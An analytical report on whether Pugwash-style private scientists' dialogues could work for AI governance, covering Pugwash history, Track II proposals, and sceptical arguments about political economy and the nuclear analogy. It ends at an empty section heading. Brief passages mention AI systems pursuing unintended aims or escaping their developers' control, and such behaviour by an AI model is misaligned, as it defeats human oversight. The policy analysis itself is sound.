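# Whether the Pugwash model of scientist diplomacy can work for AI and other emerging technologies

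## What Pugwash was and which conditions it relied on

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons and other threats to international security. They originated in a July 1955 manifesto in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered humanity and asked scientists to meet and look for ways to avert the danger. The first meeting took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. The conferences have continued since, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb before helping to found them.

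Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came to the first meeting. According to the organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2003), seven were American, three Soviet and three Japanese, while Britain and Canada had two each, and Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland one each. McMaster University's online exhibit *The First Pugwash Conference* gives the same figures. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, by the historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), lists four Soviets, possibly because some lists don't separate the scientists from the assistants who also came.

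Rotblat recalled in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that the organisers planned a single event and thought it would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants agreed on most of the agenda and voted unanimously to carry on. A committee of five (one American, one Soviet, three from Britain) then settled on two kinds of meeting. One was a conference at which scientists would clarify their own thinking about the social effects of their work. The other was a smaller gathering on immediate political problems, meant to influence governments. Large public meetings were to be rare. People who want "a Pugwash for AI" usually have the smaller gathering in mind.

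### How the model is meant to work

In this report, the Pugwash model means repeated private meetings of scientists from rival states, who attend as individuals and carry what they learn to their own governments. For the model to work, the scientists must argue over technical questions and come to trust one another, and some of them must change their minds. They must then take the new view home to leaders who listen to them. For example, the physicist Frank von Hippel says in slides published by Pugwash (2025) that American scientists convinced Soviet scientists that defences against ballistic missiles would be counterproductive, and that the Soviet scientists convinced their leadership. If any of these steps fails, the meetings may still be instructive, but they do not change policy.

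Privacy matters because a scientist who speaks only for himself can admit that the other side has a good argument, while an official delegate can hardly do so before his government has. British Pugwash (2025), the national group in the United Kingdom, describes the meetings as primarily "off the record", with participants who represent no government, and Rotblat adds that the organisers kept the media out, especially from the smaller meetings. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted an account a month after the first conference, which appeared thirty years later as *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*. In it he valued the informal conversations most, because a participant could answer with a frown or a smile without committing himself to anything.

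Attending "as an individual" meant something different for a Soviet academician than for a British professor. In his Physics Today article, Rotblat recalls that in 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked the committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress that his government was planning in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was obvious propaganda and persuaded the committee not to send delegates. Afterwards Topchiev, a member of the Communist Party, took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. The account is Rotblat's own and flatters him, but it is plausible that Topchiev did his duty in the meeting and gave his own opinion outside it.

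Scientists can contribute technical arguments that diplomats cannot. At the 1957 meeting, one of three committees estimated the harm from the fallout of all nuclear tests so far. It found the hazard small compared with those people face from natural causes, though worth watching. The committee used the same estimates to work out the effects of an unrestricted nuclear war, and concluded that it would kill hundreds of millions of people outright in the combatant countries. Physicists from Moscow and Chicago could check such a calculation together without first agreeing about communism. But in their closing statement, released to the press the day after the meeting (Pugwash 1957), the participants wrote that scientists have special competence only on the technical side, and that technical discussion is useful only if it takes account of the politics behind it.

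The usual explanation for why such arguments change minds is that scientists share a professional culture. Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist who served as science attaché in Washington, argues this from experience in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* (2003). He writes that scientists learn to respect facts, to give up opinions that others have proved wrong, and to work with colleagues abroad, so those on opposing delegations can often find common ground when national differences divide the other delegates. He also concedes that scientists often know too little about political life and that their technical solutions can overlook the human side of a problem. His account is one practitioner's judgement and includes no measurement of whether scientists change their minds more readily than lawyers or generals.

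Kraft and Sachse are more sceptical. In their reading, the founders claimed that scientists spoke a common language and could set national loyalty aside for the sake of discussion, but knew that both were mostly unattainable. Participants postured along national and bloc lines at every meeting. Yet Kraft and Sachse call the two claims myths that Pugwash could not have done without, because they gave scientists a reason to come and a place to start building trust. So the model does not need scientists to be neutral, though it may need them to be willing to act, for a few days at a time, as if neutrality were possible.

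Trust also depended on time and prior acquaintance. About 70 per cent of the participants in 1957 were physicists, several of them from the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs), and Rotblat thought this helped the meeting succeed. They had met before or had read one another's papers, so each had some idea of whom to believe. The organisers then held about two conferences a year, by invitation only, and added working groups from 1961. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, argued in a speech printed in Boutwell and Garwin (2007), *Washington Commemoration of the Pugwash 50th Anniversary*, that a principal benefit of Pugwash was that people got to know each other. Soviet and American scientists could spend an extra day or two talking among themselves before or after a conference. A single summit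 of eminent scientists would not provide this repeated contact.

For the last step, getting leaders to listen, the scientists depended on positions they held outside Pugwash. The Soviet Academy of Sciences made sure that its best people took part, such as Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm. Rotblat describes them as unafraid to depart from the official line and influential with Soviet decision-makers. Jerome Wiesner, a regular participant in the Soviet-American talks, became science adviser to President Kennedy. Kraft and Sachse report that senior American and British members tried to bring in scientists with ties to the political establishment, partly to answer the charge that Pugwash was a communist front and partly to gain access to government.

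Garwin, who spent decades as an insider, described this dependence bluntly: "Money and rank command attention; ideas and analyses do not." *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) similarly argues, from a German perspective, that most politicians prefer their own plans and heed experts who agree with them. Good advice also fails because it would lose votes, the opposition has already adopted it, or it arrives at the wrong time or reaches the wrong person. A scientist who changes his mind at a private meeting still faces these obstacles when he returns home.

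### Track II, Track 1.5 and epistemic communities

Kraft and Sachse treat early Pugwash as a forum for what political scientists call Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states who do not represent their governments. The founders' rules fit that description. Track I is the ordinary diplomacy of ministers and ambassadors, and in Track 1.5 some government officials join the unofficial talks in a private capacity. By the organisation's own account, its later nuclear workshops brought government and military figures together with scientists, and its workshops on chemical and biological weapons included official negotiators, so at least some of these were Track 1.5 dialogues. Officials can take ideas more directly to decision-makers, but their presence gives everyone more reason to be careful.

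An epistemic community is a network of experts who share knowledge and standards of evidence and whose advice governments seek. Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler developed the concept in two articles of 1992, and Adler applied it to nuclear arms control. Kraft and Sachse report that he described Pugwash as a kind of "switchboard" that connected people across the blocs. If Adler is right, each side needed its own experts whom its government would listen to, because the conferences could link such groups but not create them. Anyone copying the model would then need to check that such experts exist on each side.

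### Four conditions

Explanations of Pugwash's influence usually rest on four conditions: the relevant scientists formed a small community of physicists, governments held the knowledge of the weapons, the world was divided into two blocs, and there was a single threat that everyone could identify. All four are plausible, but it is much less clear that each was true or that the Pugwash model needed it.

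A small community matters because this kind of trust does not extend to large groups. Two dozen physicists could include a fair share of the people whose views on nuclear weapons were influential, and most of them could judge the others' competence from published work. Even in 1957, though, almost a third of the participants, including the geneticist Hermann Muller, were not physicists, and by 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. But the group that ran Pugwash stayed small. Kraft and Sachse describe an elitist network in which the committee decided whom to invite, often on personal recommendation, and one invitation did not guarantee another.

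Government control of the weapons matters because the leaders scientists were trying to persuade had the power to act on their advice. If Soviet leaders accepted that a weapon was a mistake, they could stop building it without a private owner's agreement, and no private competitor could carry on without them. But government control also made honest advice harder to get. Gottstein and Matz name nuclear weapons as a field in which virtually all experts work for governments, which they consider a problem because outsiders struggle to check those experts' claims. Pugwash relied on the presumably few people who knew the secrets, or had once known them, and could still speak for themselves.

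The division of the world into two blocs made bargaining simpler, because an agreement needed only two parties and each side knew whom it had to persuade. A channel between Washington and Moscow covered most of the danger. The 1957 Pugwash statement referred to the "two great groups of powers into which the world is divided", but its signatories, who came from ten countries including China, also saw a more complicated problem. They noted that more countries were starting to produce nuclear weapons, and they thought the greatest danger was a war between two smaller states that would draw in America and Russia on opposite sides.

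A single identifiable threat gives rivals a reason to talk, since neither gains from a catastrophe that destroys both, and it gives the talks a definite goal, such as a ban on one kind of test or a limit on one kind of missile. Garwin stressed in his speech that Pugwash concentrated on nuclear weapons from the start, and that there was always pressure to broaden it to other good causes. But the founders wanted to abolish war altogether. They wrote that limiting weapons would not be enough, though they allowed that small agreements in limited fields could be very important. Pugwash also began workshops on chemical and biological weapons in 1959, and claims in its own history that it played a part in the treaties that later banned both. If that claim is sound, a single threat was helpful but not essential.

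Pugwash is a single case, so even a detailed history of it cannot show which of the four conditions mattered. So far as they held, they held together, and nobody can rerun the Cold War with three blocs or with privately owned warheads to separate their effects. Kraft and Sachse call even the prior question, how much influence Pugwash had on governments, a thorny one. Someone who attributes whatever influence Pugwash had mainly to trust between scientists will expect the model to work for other technologies, while someone who attributes it mainly to the state's monopoly on the weapons will not.

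### Three positions on AI

People hold three positions on whether scientists could do for artificial intelligence what Pugwash is supposed to have done for nuclear weapons. The first is that small dialogues among scientists can work again. The technology executive Chehadé (2024) takes this position in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy, the internet*, which calls for a conference of no more than two dozen AI scientists from all the leading countries, free of commercial and political interests. The second is that the conditions behind Pugwash no longer exist, because private companies build the most capable systems, and AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses and no single agreed danger. The third is that private dialogue is still worth having but must also include frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose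 models, because no agreement can hold without them.

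## The case for small scientists' dialogues on the Pugwash pattern

Chehadé is not alone in wanting to keep the original form of Pugwash. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, worked out a more detailed proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Taken together, the reasons that supporters give amount to the following argument:

1. Experts in rival states share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would harm both sides.
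2. They can discuss technical questions at times when their governments cannot settle political ones.
3. If the same people meet repeatedly, they come to trust one another enough to change their minds, and they take their new views home.
4. Such meetings cost little, and a rare success is worth so much that it pays for many failures.
5. Therefore, governments or donors should pay for small, repeated, mostly technical dialogues, even if most of them achieve little.

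There is some evidence of a shared interest even between governments. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could do serious harm. The two countries later agreed to limit the use of AI in the control systems of nuclear weapons, and the number of Track II dialogues has grown. But a state can fear a catastrophe and still want to build the most powerful system first. The case for a shared interest is strongest for accidents, which nobody wants, and weaker for weapons, because a danger to one side may be an advantage to the other.

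Guest and colleagues suggest that technical questions often have clearer right answers than political ones, and that working on them together builds habits that help in policy discussions. In a Cold War example from Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Soviet participants disliked an American plan to send inspectors to look for secret nuclear tests, so Pugwash scientists proposed sealed seismic detectors instead. An equivalent question for AI might be how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But deciding what test result should lead a developer to withhold the model is partly a political question.

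The claim about trust rests mostly on testimony from people who run or attend these meetings. Nearly everyone whom Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, interviewed about Track II stressed that meeting in person is important. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly outside them, so several interviewees recommended an evening drink. Founders Pledge concludes that donors should pay for several years of meetings between the same people. It has funded such dialogues itself, so it has an interest in the question, but it acknowledges the limits of the evidence. For example, a 2006 meta-analysis found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it (an average correlation of −0.215). Founders Pledge declines to rely on this result, because prejudice may not be what divides two states,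 and a change in a few people's attitudes may not affect national policy.

### The fat-tail argument

Supporters can concede that most dialogues fail. John Halstead, who has written on how to evaluate policy organisations, noted that the benefits of policy work are often fat-tailed, meaning that very large results are more common than a bell curve would predict. A few big successes then account for most of the total benefit, so whether dialogues are worth funding depends on how large and how frequent the biggest successes are, and much less on how a typical dialogue turns out.

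In Founders Pledge's experience, a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Ten sessions at the higher price cost $3 million. As an illustration, if one such series in a hundred led to a useful arms-control agreement, each agreement would cost $300 million, which is cheap if it makes a nuclear war even slightly less likely. A series is worth funding if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost of the meetings plus their expected harm.

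The reasoning is sound, but it has two weaknesses. First, harm can be fat-tailed too. A dialogue that convinced one government that it must win a race to build advanced AI could do more damage than many other dialogues could repair. Second, the argument is hard to refute, because a long run of failures is what we would expect if it were true. Its supporters therefore need at least one large success that would not have happened without the meetings. They usually cite the 1972 ABM Treaty, on which Soviet scientists who had talked to Americans plausibly influenced their leaders. But people study the treaty because it went well, so it can show how much a dialogue may achieve but not how often dialogues succeed.

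### What Guest, Aird and Heide propose

Guest and colleagues propose a dialogue among people from at least American and Chinese institutions, most of them with a technical background in AI and none of them officially representing a government. It would deal with catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They leave deliberate misuse and other dangers to other meetings, because participants who tried to cover every harm could discuss each one only superficially.

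Even when officials are excluded, participants from one side may have closer ties to their government than those from the other. Guest and colleagues expect this of Chinese participants, as was true of Soviet scientists at Pugwash, and warn that it may limit what they can say. Closer ties may also help them get their government's attention. Founders Pledge draws on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who argued that the centralised Soviet system sometimes made influence easier because a few leaders could adopt a new idea despite strong opposition from other institutions. Founders Pledge thinks something similar could be true of China, but calls this a major uncertainty.

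Guest and colleagues based their advice on three kinds of evidence. They looked at past events that resembled the proposed dialogue, mainly Pugwash but also the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They read handbooks on Track II diplomacy by experienced practitioners. They also drew on their own knowledge of AI governance, though they admitted having little experience of safety dialogues. None of this is strong evidence. The search for past events was not systematic, the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts between groups within a country, and Chinese scientists took relatively little part in Pugwash. Nobody has compared dialogues that follow the advice with dialogues that don't, so the advice is best read as informed judgement.

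Much of the advice follows from the idea that participants should investigate a problem together rather than negotiate. The organisers should take money only from donors with no party allegiance or fixed attitude to either country, since Cyrus Eaton's funding damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States. They should invite both hawks and doves. Participants may repeat what they heard, but not who said it. If the group is deadlocked, a few members who share a specialism may do better. One of the handbooks suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners could find it easier to talk to each other than their full delegations do.

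Participants should also understand how little influence some of their counterparts have over their employers. Otherwise, a scientist who argues for caution will look dishonest when his institution does the opposite, which will damage the trust the meetings have built.

Guest and colleagues favour inviting other countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between the United States and China. But this may make it seem biased against China, because of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, only India was neither one of the two powers nor a clear American ally. They also suggest publishing a summary afterwards. If each country learns that the other's experts are worried, its developers have less reason to think their rivals would ignore any safety measures they adopted.

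For the agenda, they suggest that national regulators license the training of the most capable models, outside experts test the models before release, and governments track large clusters of AI chips. They also list precautions that individual developers could take, such as assessing a model's risks before releasing it. Five of these won agreement from 98 per cent of respondents in a survey of 51 experts, but the survey seems to have reached only people in the West. A dialogue could show whether Chinese experts agree, and whether experts still agree once somebody spells out the details.

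### Three possible harms

Explaining why AI could cause a catastrophe usually requires explaining how powerful it could become. Guest and colleagues warn that some listeners will conclude that their own side should build it first, and say they have repeatedly seen this reaction. They recommend that facilitators keep the discussion on safety and away from military uses, such as cyberattacks or detecting submarines. This may help, but facilitators who set the agenda cannot control the conclusions people draw from it.

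Participants could also lose influence at home if others accuse them of consorting with an adversary or officials think they are conducting foreign policy without permission. This happened to several people associated with Pugwash. President Johnson's administration stayed away from the conferences because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Guest and colleagues reply that everyone benefits when rivals understand a common danger, and that rivals have often discussed such dangers. They add that organisers can make clear that participants speak only for themselves. But Pugwash had the same good arguments and the same rule, and some of its participants still lost influence. Scientists with close ties to government probably have the most to lose, and they are the ones the model most needs.

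Finally, a conversation about safety could spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems, because the two subjects overlap. Guest and colleagues see three risks: institutions may forbid their staff to attend, progress may speed up and leave less time for safety work, and more actors may become able to build dangerous systems. They think the added risk is small because a researcher who wants to share an idea can already publish it, and one who doesn't will be especially careful in front of rivals. They suggest that organisers who are still concerned ban the sharing of technical details or leave out researchers who work on the most advanced systems. Their argument is convincing about deliberate sharing but less so about accidental disclosure, and without those researchers the meeting would lack the people who know the systems best.

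### Whether the authors have changed their view

None of the three seems to have withdrawn the proposal, but Guest has since given more weight to the risk of leaks. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, treat leaks as one of the main objections policymakers are likely to raise. They also warn, as the 2023 paper hardly did, that a participant might reveal how capable his country's systems are even if he says nothing about how to build them. He might do so on purpose, to win trust, or by accident, while describing what companies are investing in. A rival could then prepare a response or exploit a weakness.

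Their example of overlap between safety and capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, and therefore both safer and more useful, including to a rival's armed forces. Guest and Williams respond with a list of topics that carry less risk, such as how developers carry out safety tests, which dangers need an international agreement, and what nobody should build. They leave open how much safety a government should give up to prevent leaks. Restricting the topics in this way would keep the dialogue but narrow the technical conversation that was supposed to build trust.

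Heide later organised such meetings himself. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page of the research organisation FAR.AI, he helped develop the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which hosts them. SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025) lists him as the Forum's executive director. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as the same kind of exchange as Pugwash.

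IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends that the two countries set up a standing channel for communication before an AI accident causes a crisis. It takes lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea. The proposal is compatible with scientists' meetings, but it gives the urgent work to the standing channel.

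### Researchers and arms control

The most recent argument for giving scientists a larger role concerns military AI, a subject that Guest and colleagues would rather avoid. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that neither its diplomacy nor its technical tools are ready for military AI. They conclude that AI researchers must help lead the work of making both ready. Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

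Advocates of these dialogues mainly argue that any treaty on military AI would depend on people who understand the systems, because diplomats cannot solve the problem of verification on their own. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside. Experts built a device that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

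Fujimoto and Benz propose three lines of research. The first is to develop ways of checking military AI, including agreements on which parts of a system inspectors may see (such as its code, training data or logs) and tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing power that armed forces use. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better for military systems than for AI in general, but present this as a hypothesis to test. The second is to study how adversaries can cooperate, and the third is to study how to measure the gradual loss of human control over military decisions. More speculatively, they suggest that AI models could take part in epistemic communities.

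This is a good argument for involving scientists, but only a partial one for the Pugwash model. Fujimoto and Benz mention the conferences briefly, as a famous example, and call for open dialogue between experts from many disciplines, whereas Pugwash held small private meetings. They also acknowledge that inspections can expose military weaknesses, and that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They answer that such obstacles make the danger more urgent. That urgency is a reason to develop the tools, but it doesn't show that governments would accept them.

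### What supporters must show

Supporters of small dialogues must show that at least one past series changed a government's decision. Otherwise, the fat-tail argument has no success to weigh against the failures. They must also show that the scientists who can attend today understand the leading systems, and that leaders in both Washington and Beijing listen to them. A joint statement would be weak evidence of such influence. It would be much more persuasive if a participant changed his mind at a meeting and his government later adopted the same view for the reasons he brought home.

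These dialogues also need a subject that participants can discuss without giving away secrets, and on which a technical answer would change what governments or developers do. Safety testing is a plausible candidate if the participants know enough about the models. Trust must also grow quickly enough to be useful. The Pugwash scientists had years to get to know one another while the basic questions about nuclear weapons stayed much the same. But a group that discusses AI once or twice a year may find that the systems have changed each time it meets.

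## The case that the conditions for Pugwash no longer hold

The speed at which AI changes is one of several reasons to doubt that the Pugwash model would work again. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) lists it among three differences between nuclear weapons and AI, all of which recur in later criticism. Henry Kissinger negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union as an American official, and Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. They thought the history of the nuclear age offered the best guidance available, but that AI differed from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembled them.

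### Three differences between nuclear weapons and AI

Governments led the development of nuclear technology, but private companies lead the development of AI. Kissinger and Allison judged that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms were far ahead of any comparable government effort, and that companies competing so fiercely would give too little weight to national interests. This makes the last step of the Pugwash model harder. Soviet leaders could stop building a weapon on their own authority, but an American president who comes to think a new AI model is dangerous has to make a company withhold it, probably through a law that the company opposes. Governments do regulate private industries such as banking and airlines, so this is possible, but it takes more steps.

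AI is also digital, while nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count. According to Kissinger and Allison, the superpowers accepted constraints where each could verify what the other was doing. Outsiders can hardly observe how a state deploys AI, so even scientists who agree about a danger may be unable to propose a limit that their governments could verify.

Kissinger had earlier seen a related problem with the talks themselves. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) quotes him as saying that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". American physicists could explain to Soviet colleagues why missile defences were destabilising without weakening the United States. If an advantage in AI depends on what the rival doesn't know, a participant who speaks candidly may give some of that advantage away.

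Finally, arms control developed over decades, and Kissinger and Allison thought AI was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. They wanted restraints in place before states built AI into their security systems. Fujimoto and Benz, who accept all three differences, suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want AI to do for their security. They favor confidence-building measures instead, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. It may therefore be both too early and nearly too late to negotiate, because states don't know what they would be giving up until they depend on AI.

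Kissinger and Allison still urged Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss AI arms control in private and to set up an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists modelled on Track II. They also considered the United States and China the only two AI superpowers, which would make the bargaining about as simple as in the Cold War. Someone can accept all three differences and still decide that scientists should meet sooner.

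The sceptical conclusion also depends on the premise that governments would not act on what their scientists learned. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to Kissinger and Allison, gives one reason they might not. Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while enforcing export controls aimed at China.

### Whether knowledge is what is missing

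Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) develop that premise much more fully in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House. They argue that international governance of AI has failed because of its political economy rather than a lack of foresight. Political economy here means who would gain or lose from restraint and who has the power to refuse it.

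They describe a deadlock in which almost everyone has a reason to refuse an agreement. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Smaller countries mostly want access to the technology, and international bodies cannot enforce rules on the leading AI states. Regulators also have far less money than the firms they would regulate. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while an industry estimate from December 2025 put the biggest data-centre operators' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone.

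If this is right, it undermines the basis of the Pugwash model, which is a way of getting knowledge to leaders who lack it. Better-informed scientists are of little use to leaders who already understand the danger but hold back from agreement because restraint would require them to give up too much.

How damaging this is depends on the scientists' message. The lesson that missile defences were counterproductive was useful to a leader who cared only about Soviet security, because the defences would have provoked the other side into building more missiles. Suppose instead that scientists tell both leaders that racing to build more powerful AI endangers everyone, and that a country which slows down alone will fall behind. Both leaders could believe this and keep racing, because neither has any assurance that the other will slow down too. Scientists who speak only for themselves cannot give that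 assurance.

AI probably presents both situations. A government should want to know that its own system might escape its control, whatever its rivals do. But Wilkinson and colleagues think the two powers are competing for a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. If leaders believe this, they will accept many of the risks that scientists warn them about.

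The claim that foresight is not the problem is nevertheless too strong, even on Wilkinson and colleagues' own account. One barrier they describe is that allies and rivals disagree about basic facts, and they say international agreements cannot proceed without a shared assessment of the risks. The Pugwash scientists tried to produce such an assessment when they estimated the harm from fallout. But Wilkinson and colleagues also note that many people now treat scientific expertise as partisan, so a joint assessment might carry less weight than it did in 1957.

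The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives further evidence that knowledge is missing. It summarises a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks, who repeatedly observed that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers don't understand how nuclear forces operate. A sceptic could reply that this gap lies between engineers and officials in the same country, and that an American engineer can explain a model to the Pentagon without first meeting anyone from China.

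### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse for governments than cooperating. They don't want a crisis and call preparing for one second-best. Their evidence comes from interviews, desk research and three earlier crises.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt all the major economies at once and led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on bank capital. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little international governance followed. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count and led to almost no lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic, partly because states disputed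 where the virus came from and who was to blame. Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules if its cause is clear, it harms the major powers equally, and experts with authority in the field and suitable institutions already exist.

This is a reasonable reading of three cases, but they were chosen for their variety, and nobody has tested the conditions on others. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, as Kissinger and Allison recount. That failure fits the condition about equal harm, since only one power had the bomb, but it also shows that a shock as great as Hiroshima can open a debate without producing an agreement.

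Wilkinson and colleagues still see a use for scientists. They recommend draft treaties, emergency powers for governments, a formal role in crisis response for national AI safety institutes, private diplomatic channels and networks of experts who already know one another. Their model for a ready-made text is an American-led draft on refrigerant gases, which existed for years before governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They also credit the IDAIS meetings with helping experts from different countries agree on the need for "red lines", things that AI systems or their developers must never do. But they give scientists a more modest job than the Pugwash model does. Scientists need to have contacts and proposals ready for when an emergency changes their leaders' minds, but they don't need to change those minds themselves in ordinary times.

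### How much nuclear history can teach

Both sides of this argument draw on the Cold War, and some critics object to the analogy itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI. Besides the differences that Kissinger and Allison list, critics commonly object that AI is a general-purpose technology and that experts disagree about its risks. Some of the works also acknowledge that the nuclear age, like Pugwash itself, is a single case.

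Horowitz and Kahn (2025) take the objection furthest in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few states can keep from the rest. They argue that AI has no equivalent input because smugglers move advanced chips across borders and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. The strategic value of AI also rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

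These are strong arguments against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and Horowitz and Kahn mainly oppose doing that. They are weaker arguments against private meetings, because two dozen scientists can discuss a danger whether or not anyone can control the materials behind it. The argument about gradual value does apply to such meetings, though. Physicists could debate whether a particular defensive system should exist, but a technology that improves a little every month has fewer obvious stopping points. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda adds that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead spread as electricity and aviation did. If he is right, anyone waiting for a crisis may not get one.

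Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI does not closely resemble the bomb. Her review probably makes the analogy look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations and so excludes writers who reject the comparison without recommending anything based on it.

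Some of the lessons she collects still support the sceptics. In a 2025 study she summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an interest in limiting further spread. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. On that account, political conditions must come first, and scientists can at most help governments recognise when those conditions exist.

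Recent nuclear history also suggests that the conditions for Pugwash no longer hold. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues that the reciprocity behind Cold War treaties could also make AI safer. But it acknowledges that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. The Pugwash Conferences were still meeting throughout this period. Whatever they contributed to earlier agreements, they could not preserve those agreements once the governments had lost interest.

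### Whether talking is cheap

Supporters can answer much of this by pointing out that meetings cost very little. The sceptics' best reply is that a dialogue can delay or displace other action, which matters more than the bill for flights and hotels. A politician can point to a dialogue as proof of action, and a company can ask legislators to wait for its results. The small group of officials and experts involved also has less time for other work. Horowitz and Kahn make this last complaint about plans for an "IAEA for AI", which they think divert effort from practical standards for particular uses.

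Suppose one series of meetings in a hundred leads to a useful agreement, and another one in a hundred gives a government an excuse to drop a law that would have done as much good. The expected benefit is then zero, even before subtracting the cost of the meetings. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

Critics of the public summits think something like this has already happened. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* contrasts four years of summits, declarations and voluntary frameworks with the increasingly reckless behaviour of large technology companies. The Wire's *Paris summit showed policymakers ignore AI harm* accuses industry leaders of deflecting regulation by shaping what policymakers hear. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes the milder claim that governance initiatives are more a patchwork of guiding principles than a set of binding rules.

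None of this shows that talks caused the shortage of rules. Governments may hold summits because binding rules are hard to agree on, and the Carnegie Endowment's own list includes some binding measures, such as the European Union's AI Act. Private meetings are also a poor way for governments to look as if they are acting, since few voters have heard of them. The risk that governments will use them this way grows when participants publish a joint statement that officials can welcome and then ignore.

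### What would count against the sceptics

The sceptical position would be much weaker if a government accepted a limit on AI that made it give up something it wanted, did so before any crisis, and had records showing that the decisive argument came from scientists who had heard it at a private meeting. The agreement between the United States and China to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons is some evidence against the sceptics, because no accident forced it. But it probably required neither side to give up anything it wanted, so it is little evidence about harder cases.

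A crisis would test the Chatham House argument in particular. If a serious AI accident with a clear cause harmed both the United States and China and they still agreed on nothing, waiting for a crisis would look no more realistic than holding dialogues. If they agreed quickly, and officials worked from a text that scientists from the two countries had already drafted in private, that would be strong evidence that the meetings had been worth holding during the deadlock.

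## The case for a broader forum that includes companies

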